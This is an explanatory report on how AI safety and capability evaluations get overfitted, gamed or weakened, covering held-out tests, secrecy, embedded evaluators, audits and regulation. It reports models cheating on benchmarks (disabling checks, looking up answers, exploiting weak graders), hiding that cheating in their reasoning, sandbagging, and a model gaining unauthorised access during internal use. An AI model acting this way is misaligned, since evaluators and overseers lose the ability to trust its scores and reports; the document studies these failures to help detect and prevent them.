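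In 2025, CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating by giving each one to several AI reviewers, along with the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). CAISI kept cases where the reviewers' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10, and people then checked every success that CAISI reported as cheating.

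| Test | How models cheated | Share of runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later, repaired version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the grader's tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

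On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so a private test doesn't prevent this kind of cheating if its grader is weak.

These shares are low, but CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes, and its reviewers may have missed some cases. Cheating can also affect scores more on other tests. CAISI cites Scale AI's finding that models had looked up benchmark answers online, and that their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

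Reading a sample of transcripts isn't enough to find rare cheating. If 0.3% of runs involve cheating, someone who reads 100 at random has a 74% chance of seeing none. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends using AI to review transcripts. It also recommends scoring checks that the model can't see and encourages evaluators to share transcripts. When users found that models could look up future fixes in SWE-bench's code history, they could work out the effect on past results because the leaderboard had published its logs.

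Reviewers need to examine what a model did as well as its stated reasons. The UK's AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are much higher than CAISI's partly because they include all attempts, while CAISI's table counts only runs that succeeded through cheating.

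Transcripts can reveal cheating that makes a capability score too high, but they can also reveal why a score is too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found refusals and faulty tool use, among other problems. An evaluator checking a low dangerous-capability score should look for these two first.

### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing old and new items can show that a result depends on the test, but not which part of the test it depends on. Ferrara proposes a method called differential probing to narrow this down. The evaluator keeps the task the same, changes one feature at a time and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. For a refusal test, the five features in the proposal might be varied like this:

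| Feature | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Prompt pattern | Put a bare request inside an ordinary conversation |
| Metadata | Use a normal customer account instead of an evaluator's |
| Identity of the user | Make the user sound like an office worker instead of a researcher |
| Overall mix of inputs | Scatter the requests among everyday ones |
| Signs of oversight | Remove a notice that someone is monitoring the conversation |

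Suppose harmful answers rise by one or two points after four of these changes, but by 30 points when the requests appear inside ordinary conversations. The evaluator then has good reason to suspect that the refusals depend on the format of the prompt. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on a commercial model.

Ferrara hasn't yet tested the method. OpenAI ran an experiment in which it told agents what an evaluation measured. The results show that changing a single feature can be informative, but the experiment didn't test the full method. Ferrara acknowledges that the method would miss a model that reacts to a feature other than the five it covers, and that it can show what behaviour depends on but not the mechanism.

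Few changes to a prompt affect only one thing. A request can become less suspicious when it appears in a conversation about someone's job, and it may be right for a model to answer a pharmacist differently from a teenager. The evaluator therefore has to judge whether each change should have affected the answer. Evaluators also need access to the model the public uses. Someone testing Llama 4 only through LMArena couldn't have discovered that the public was getting a different model, however carefully they varied the prompts.

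### Blind spots that old and new items share

To make a fair comparison, evaluators try to write new items that closely match the old ones. The closer the match, the more likely the new items are to leave out the same things. Suppose a safeguard test uses only single requests in English, and the safeguard fails on 2% of both the known and the fresh prompts. It might still fail on 40% of requests that a user builds up over a long conversation. Adding a thousand fresh prompts of the same kind would make the evaluator more certain that the known and fresh failure rates were the same, but it wouldn't test long conversations.

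An evaluator who changes a test's features one at a time can only check the features they think of. New test items also can't correct for a faulty grader that marks every version, or for a model that recognises every version as a test.

A test suite can miss a lot even when overfitting isn't the main problem, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought there was little risk that the model had overfitted to its alignment tests. Yet the most concerning behaviour in the early pilot appeared when staff used the model for complex work inside the company, not in the evaluations. Anthropic later added training against behaviours such as gaining unauthorised access and destructively working around obstacles. It admitted that when it first deployed the model internally, it hadn't known how much risk the model posed.

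## How held-out tests work and why they lose value with use

Fresh items written after a release can show that a score was misleading, but by then people are already using the model. A held-out test can show this before release. An evaluator might write 600 harmful requests from one source, shuffle them, give the developer 400 and keep the other 200 private. The developer tunes its safeguard on the 400. The evaluator then runs the finished safeguard on the private 200 and reports that result.

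Because the requests were split randomly between the public and private sets, the two sets should be about equally hard. If the safeguard fails on 1% of the public requests and 6% of the private ones, most of the difference is probably due to overfitting, and the evaluator doesn't need a reference model to rule out the possibility that the private requests are harder. MLCommons' AILuminate and METR's plan for public development tasks and non-public test tasks both use this kind of split.

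Most of the evidence about such splits comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants download all the test questions without the answers and submit an answer to each. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows their scores on one part of the test. Their scores on the other part decide the winner, and entrants can't tell which questions are in which part.

### Hiding the items or the kind of task

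A private set hides particular items, but usually not the kind of task. If a developer knows that the 200 private items are single requests in English for help with chemical weapons, it can write thousands of similar requests and train on those. Its public and private scores then improve together, so no gap appears between them. If real attackers mostly ask in other ways, the developer has overfitted its safeguard without seeing any of the private items.

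Developers openly train on tasks that resemble benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers compared these tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which tests the same sort of work. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can keep copied and reworded benchmark items out of training, but not other tasks of the same kind.

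*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that this is hard to avoid, because a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be used for training. Some software platforms, such as Harbor, support both benchmarking and training.

Evaluators can't completely hide what kind of task a test uses, because safety frameworks list the dangers they cover and readers of a system card need to know roughly what the test measured. But evaluators can withhold details such as the test's languages, the length of its conversations and how it disguises harmful requests.

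### What each reported score gives away

A private test can also lose value when a developer uses its scores to decide which changes to keep. Suppose a developer makes a small change to a safeguard, sends it for testing and keeps the change if the private score improves. Some of the changes it keeps will be real improvements, while others will just happen to suit those 200 requests. After fifty rounds, the safeguard may fit the private set well even though the developer has never read any of it.

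Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect on data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and one of two labels chosen at random, and put half in a training set and half in a holdout. They then picked out numbers that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. The score was inflated because they had used the same holdout to choose the numbers and to test the classifier.

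Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the developer learns from each test:

1. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm compares its scores on the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they roughly agree.
3. If they are far apart, the algorithm returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
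4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

This prevented the overfitting on the random data, but the formal guarantee needs far more items than any safety test has. By the paper's formula, keeping 100 answers within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence takes more than five million held-out items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use. Their experiment worked with looser settings, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

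An entrant in a contest can also extract information deliberately. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on questions with two possible answers. The entrant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question. The gain grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to questions. With 4,000 questions, about 800 submissions would raise the reported score to roughly 60%, while accuracy on any other questions stayed at 50%. With 200 questions, 40 submissions would be enough.

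A developer can't use this attack on a fully hidden safety test because it requires the questions. But the developer can do something similar with whole models by combining changes from the variants that scored best.

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant can't learn from small, mostly random differences. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the Ladder can still allow severe overfitting when the test is small, as many safety tests are. Entrants can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, and a company has the same advantage if its teams each submit their own variants. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion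 to the number of accounts.

A release gate could reveal even less by reporting only whether a model passed. Suppose an unsafe model has a 0.1% chance of passing a hidden test through a lucky draw of items. Because the developer hears only "fail" until a model passes, it could have listed its attempts in advance, so 20 attempts with unsafe models give it at most a 2% chance of a lucky pass.

More detailed feedback quickly weakens this protection. Dwork and colleagues prove that after a developer has received k yes-or-no answers about a test, the chance of a misleading result on its next attempt can be up to 2^k times as high. With separate verdicts on ten topics, that factor is 1,024, which raises the upper limit on a 0.1% chance to more than 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

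But a developer that is told only that its model failed can't tell what to fix. OpenAI repaired the refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because SecureBio told it where they were weak. An evaluator that gives this kind of feedback needs a second hidden test set for the final decision, since the developer will have tuned its model to the first.

### Overfitting in older machine-learning contests

In practice, repeated use of a test did much less damage to older machine-learning research than these results might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had been using to compare models for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, and every model did worse on the new sets.

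| Test | Model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | cudaconvnet, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet | Best model on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The better models tended to lose less accuracy, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of reuse had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to tune to the old images. Each additional point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the equivalent figure for ImageNet was about 1.1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate images for ImageNet, the models' accuracies almost exactly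 matched the original ones.

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because most of its contests split one test set at random into public and private parts. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little sign of overfitting to the public part, and even among the top submissions the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small tests or splits that weren't random. In one contest on brain recordings, for example, the organisers divided the data by person.

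Overfitting did hurt some entrants. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that one team in a contest on Higgs boson data adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a more recent review of Kaggle, still found that public and private scores generally move together, though some contests had large gaps.

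Blum and Hardt offer an explanation for the mild results. If entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily.

Overfitting may matter more at a release gate than in a Kaggle contest. A contestant who overfits to the public leaderboard risks losing on the private one, but a developer may face no further test after the gate. Safety tests are also often small, like those in the Kaggle contests where overfitting occurred. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a model with 90% accuracy, but it can decide whether a safeguard passes. With a maximum failure rate of 2.5%, a safeguard that fails 3.5% of the time will pass if overfitting lowers its measured failure rate by one point.

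The contest results also cover only new items of the same kind. Recht and colleagues tried hard to make their new test set match the original ImageNet, and the best model's accuracy still fell by 11 points. A safeguard has to work against people who are actively looking for requests unlike those in the test.

### Drawing tasks at random

If a developer can specialise in a kind of task, an evaluator might hide which kinds it will test. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer then chooses a model to maximise its expected score, and the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the result. The evaluator does not know all the tasks that matter to society.

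They first prove that no fixed, published suite is enough if it leaves out part of what matters. The developer gains nothing by working on tasks outside the suite, so its best-scoring model could do badly on an important task that the suite omits. The proof shows that this can happen with any such suite, not that every published suite does serious harm.

Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden collection. The developer's best strategy is to maximise its average performance over every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely each one seems. It therefore has a reason to prepare for tasks that aren't in the collection. For example, the evaluator might have prompts only in English, but if the developer thinks Swahili prompts are possible, it will put some effort into Swahili.

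The same reasoning applies to the team that had 100 days to divide between two protections and neglected the one it knew would not be tested. If a coin toss decides which protection is tested, the team does best by dividing its time equally, which is also best for safety.

The result depends on what the developer expects to be tested. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance, where B is the largest possible difference in score between two models on any one task. The distance is 0 if the developer expects tasks to appear in exact proportion to their importance, and 1 if it expects only tasks that don't matter. A developer that never considers Swahili will ignore it even if the test tasks are drawn at random.

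A single task gives a very noisy score. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a large collection, the variance of the average score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of scores between tasks. Drawing more tasks therefore makes the result more precise, but it also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tends to ask, and the developer can specialise in that before the next test.

After the developer has seen m tasks, the bound on society's loss is 4B·m/(m + |F|), where |F| is the number of tasks that matter. The table applies this bound to 1,000 tasks. The last column assumes that scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points.

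| Tasks drawn per round | m/(m + 1,000) after 4 rounds | m/(m + 1,000) after 20 rounds | Standard error of each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.17 | About 9 points |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | About 4 points |

An evaluator that draws 10 tasks a round instead of 50 can run 20 rounds instead of four before the developer learns the same amount, but the standard error of each round's result is more than twice as large.

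These fractions come from an upper limit, so they don't predict the actual loss. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once the fraction passes 0.25, which happens in the seventh round at 50 tasks a round. The calculation assumes the developer starts with correct beliefs about what matters and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen 1,000 tasks. A developer with weaker initial beliefs would specialise sooner.

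### Correcting the mix of tasks

Because developers can learn what an evaluator tends to ask, Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep changing the mix of tasks as well as the items. User complaints, incident reports and audits can reveal what the test has missed, and the evaluator then adds tasks to cover it. The developer still learns what the evaluator tends to ask, but the test gradually gets closer to measuring what matters.

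A simulation of this used 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. The simulation had 400 tasks drawing on eight skills, and the evaluator initially knew only tasks that used four of those skills. Without correction, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. With correction, the loss peaked and then declined.

They also give a formula for the number of tasks to draw, k = σρ|F|/(√(ρ|F|) − σ), where σ is the standard deviation of task scores, |F| is the number of tasks available, and ρ is the share of the mix that the evaluator replaces each round. With 1,000 tasks, a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tenth of the mix replaced each round, the formula gives about three tasks. A score from three tasks would have a standard error of about 0.17, which is far too noisy for a release decision. The number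 is so low because the formula gives a unit of variance no more weight than a unit of lost performance. A regulator that could block a safe model by mistake would want many more tasks.

Correction is also slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

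A benchmark with hidden items can still test the wrong mix of abilities. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for AI in which language models play some of the companies and other participants. In the simulation, moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden part rewarded.

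### When the developer wants a low score

In Truong and colleagues' model, the developer wants high scores and can get them only by making its AI model better at the tasks. This fits some safeguard tests reasonably well, because a developer that doesn't know which attacks to expect has to defend against many. The test still needs to include harmless requests, or an AI model that refused everything would score well whichever attacks were drawn.

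A dangerous-capability test is different because the developer may want a low score. If the developer lowers the score by removing the dangerous ability, drawing tasks at random helps, because the developer has to remove the ability broadly rather than only for a few known tasks. But keeping the tasks secret doesn't protect against weak elicitation, which lowers the score on every task the evaluator might draw.

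Noise also helps a developer that wants its model to score below a threshold. Suppose a model's true average is 85%, the threshold is 80%, and scores vary between tasks as in the table above. With 10 tasks, the model has roughly a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold by luck. With 50 tasks, the chance is about 12%. An evaluator that draws few tasks to protect its collection will therefore miss dangerous models more often.

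### Publishing the test or keeping it secret

Economists have studied when an overseer should reveal what it will check. Edward Lazear showed in 2006 that announcing the checks can sometimes be better, despite the usual objection that it encourages "teaching to the test". *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) summarises his finding that, when people don't respond much to penalties, an overseer that can monitor only a few actions may gain by saying which ones.

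Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous request, and a test covers 10 of them. Protecting against each kind costs a developer $20,000, and the developer pays a penalty for each tested kind it hasn't protected against.

| Penalty for each kind | Kinds protected if the test is secret | Kinds protected if the developer knows the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | 10 |
| $500,000 | 100 | 10 |

If the test is secret, each kind has a 10% chance of being in it. A $100,000 penalty then costs the developer $10,000 on average, which is less than the cost of protection, while a $500,000 penalty costs it $50,000. Failing a release gate can delay an entire product, so secrecy will often be the better choice. If the test is only advisory, or the regulator rarely enforces the result, publishing the test might achieve more.

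Leitner and Williams study a case closer to a release gate. In its stress tests, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own statistical models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would survive. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Fed, warned that "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". A bank that knew the models could take risks that the models measured badly.

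In Leitner and Williams's model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only a rough estimate and fails the bank if that estimate is too low. If the regulator reveals a passing estimate in advance, the bank buys the risky asset even when it knows the estimate is too optimistic. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank is more careful but may avoid risky assets that would be good for society.

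An AI developer facing a secret safeguard test might likewise make its model refuse many harmless requests, or hold back a model that is safe enough to release. In Leitner and Williams's model, the remedy is to keep the test secret but make it easier to pass. They prove that full secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

Partial disclosure can be better than either full disclosure or secrecy. The regulator could tell a bank only whether its estimate is above or below some level, so that a bank with a low estimate knows to be careful. If banks differ widely but all face the same pass mark, full disclosure can be better than secrecy. That may matter for AI, since a single threshold might have to cover both a company selling controlled access to a large model and one releasing the weights of a small model.

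The Fed has recently moved towards disclosure, after business groups sued it, arguing that its secrecy broke the law on how agencies make rules. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on its stress-test models, the framework for designing its recession scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* reports that the Board approved the proposals by six votes to one. According to Hintze (2026), the Fed issued the final 2026 scenarios in February 2026, with supporting models and data, while the longer-term disclosure framework was still open for comment.

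The banks had a reasonable complaint, because a company that fails a secret test can't easily tell whether the test was wrong. AI developers could make the same complaint about a secret test that a model must pass before release. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests a compromise in which evaluators publish the procedure but not the items in use. An evaluator could disclose how it chose the items, who checked them, how it graded the answers and how large the errors were. Developers would still learn something about the kind of task, but they would have a basis for challenging a result.

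### Replacing used items

Evaluators can also retire items after using them. A hidden collection of 1,000 items, with 50 used each round, lasts 20 rounds. Other evaluators write new items continually. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month from recent sources, so earlier models can't have trained on the new tasks.

Test items for dangerous abilities are harder to replace, because few people can write them and, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues, the cost rises as models improve. The WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge cost roughly $50 each, so replacing 50 of them would cost about $2,500, but a new cyber range like AISI's Zero Energy could take months to build.

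Matching the difficulty of the old items is hard even for researchers who copy the original method, as the drop on ImageNet shows. If the new items in a release test are slightly harder, a model could fail when it would have passed a month earlier. One way to avoid this is to write a large collection of items at the start, divide it at random into sealed batches and open one batch for each release. Recht and colleagues wanted to use such a reserve but knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

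Test items go out of date even in sealed batches. A test built on an undisclosed software flaw becomes much easier once somebody publishes the flaw, even if the test remains secret. Evaluators therefore have to check old batches before using them, and may need to run an unchanged reference model to see whether the difficulty has shifted.

A canary string is a unique code placed in a benchmark's files so that developers can search for it and exclude those files from training data. An outsider can also ask a model to complete the code. If it succeeds, its training data almost certainly included the code, though possibly from a web page about the benchmark rather than from the test itself. A model that can't complete the code may still have trained on the test items.

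A search for exact text can miss paraphrases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that it can also miss data sets derived from a benchmark. A developer can catch some of this material by also searching for near-duplicates and text with a similar meaning, as the researchers did with the 1,535 command-line tasks.

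## Who writes, keeps and runs the tests

A held-out test is useful only while the people who train and tune the model don't have its items. Even if the evaluator keeps the file private, running the test can expose the items, because evaluators usually reach an unreleased model through the developer's API, an interface that sends each prompt to the developer's servers. If the developer stores those prompts, it has a copy of the test after the first run.

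The developer can promise to delete the test prompts, but the evaluator then depends on that promise, much as Epoch AI depended on OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train on FrontierMath. If the evaluator ran the model on its own computers, the prompts would stay private, but the developer would have to trust the evaluator with the model's weights.

### Four arrangements

| Who runs the test | Who sees the items | Do prompts reach the developer's servers? | Who may publish | What the developer can learn before release |
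|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside the developer | That team, and any colleagues it doesn't keep out | Yes | The developer | Every score, and the items if the separation fails |
| A contracted evaluator | The evaluator, and the developer if it reads the prompts | Usually | The evaluator, within the terms of its contract | Whatever the evaluator reports, often while tuning continues |
| A government institute | The institute and its partners | Yes, unless the model runs on government computers | The institute, which may hold back sensitive details | Results and advice on fixes |
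| A standards body | Its staff, while the public sees practice items | Usually | The standards body | Practice scores, then an official grade |

An internal team can start testing months before a release and can examine the training data and the failed variants. But it works for the company that wants to launch. It can log every run and store its test items where training staff can't open them, though outsiders have to take the company's word for this.

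Contracted evaluators usually bring their own tests. OpenAI says its independent lab work is open-ended and outside teams choose the methods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. With early access, the developer has time to repair real faults, but it can also tune the model to whatever the evaluator reports. An evaluator can limit this by saving part of its test for the launch candidate.

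The developer also usually chooses and pays the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditing and industry. It also calls for standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

A government institute can write tests that use classified knowledge, which a developer is unlikely to have in its training data. Anthropic values governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and says their feedback has helped it improve its safeguards. So a developer can learn a lot from tests without seeing their items.

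The institute may depend on the developer for access, and a secret test can't serve as a release gate if the developer can skip it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

A standards body such as MLCommons gives every company the same test, and no single company commissions it. But companies with an interest in the grades help support the consortium. Its hidden prompts also have to resemble its practice prompts fairly closely, or developers would complain that they had prepared for a different test.

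### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

Сизов (2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted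 information.

These terms are a clear improvement on the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any part of a lighter review that METR had begun earlier, or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Redactions mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR says the company could redact any non-public information from that assessment,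 which sounds broader than the categories in the October announcement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly crossed by then.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the speedup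 was more clearly below two than Anthropic did.

An embedded evaluator can also investigate overfitting in ways an outsider can't, by finding out how often the company ran a test, how many variants it tried and what it changed after each failure. But access to the company doesn't give the evaluator a held-out test. If METR kept new test items on a laptop supplied by Anthropic, the company might be able to read them.

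Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. This answers part of Gyges's criticism by showing that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but METR still can't stop a release.

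OpenAI announced its own programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's project bears most directly on overfitting. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit says it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations to see how well they capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It is assessing the tests as well as the models. This kind of review is a good opportunity to find out whether OpenAI has trained its models on situations close to those in its tests.

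Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a broader project, in which six people would work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team would examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

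Critics thought the programme fell short from the start. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the pilots don't meet that commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from other safety researchers.

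In early December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. A company that can narrow an assessment's scope halfway through can avoid an unwelcome result without a veto. The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its working conditions.

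### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks, with API access to several versions of a model | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
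| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, interviews and samples of training and testing logs | Sloppy safety work and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and training data | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

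In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all of the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year.

An AAL-1 auditor runs private tests, which could expose a safeguard fitted to familiar prompts. But the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so the company could still get a low capability score by supplying a weak checkpoint. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's own evaluations and look for sandbagging. They also check that the company deployed the model they examined, which would have revealed the switch between Meta's two Maverick models. Auditors can't search all the training data for test items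 until AAL-3.

The paper proposes countering Goodhart's law by giving auditors control over what they measure. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of confirming results on tests that the company selected, change the scope when they find something unexpected, and protect their criteria against gaming. The paper also recommends making audit procedures standardised, transparent and reproducible wherever possible. These aims conflict, because a company can prepare for a standard procedure. The compromise in *The Benchmark Ceiling* is to publish the procedure but not the test items, which would reduce the conflict.

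Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is enough to audit yet. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. Greater access helps an auditor confirm that a company ran its tests as described, but if the tests are poor, the auditor may confidently confirm a meaningless score.

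### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more than the American rules do. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, it requires evaluations by qualified independent evaluators as well as by the company itself. A company can skip the independent evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code also requires evaluations to be scientifically valid, and its examples of good evidence include keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings. It doesn't require a secret, held-out test before release.

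California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. When they release a model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but a company could comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

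Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. How much the audits reveal about overfitting will depend on what auditors do, since they can check that a company followed its published framework without running any new tests.

| Rule | Published framework | Independent evaluation | Held-out tests or contamination checks |
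|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, at least in summary where needed | Yes, with exceptions | Contamination control as an example of good practice |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, only disclosure of third parties' role | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Annual audits from 2028 | Depends on how auditors work |
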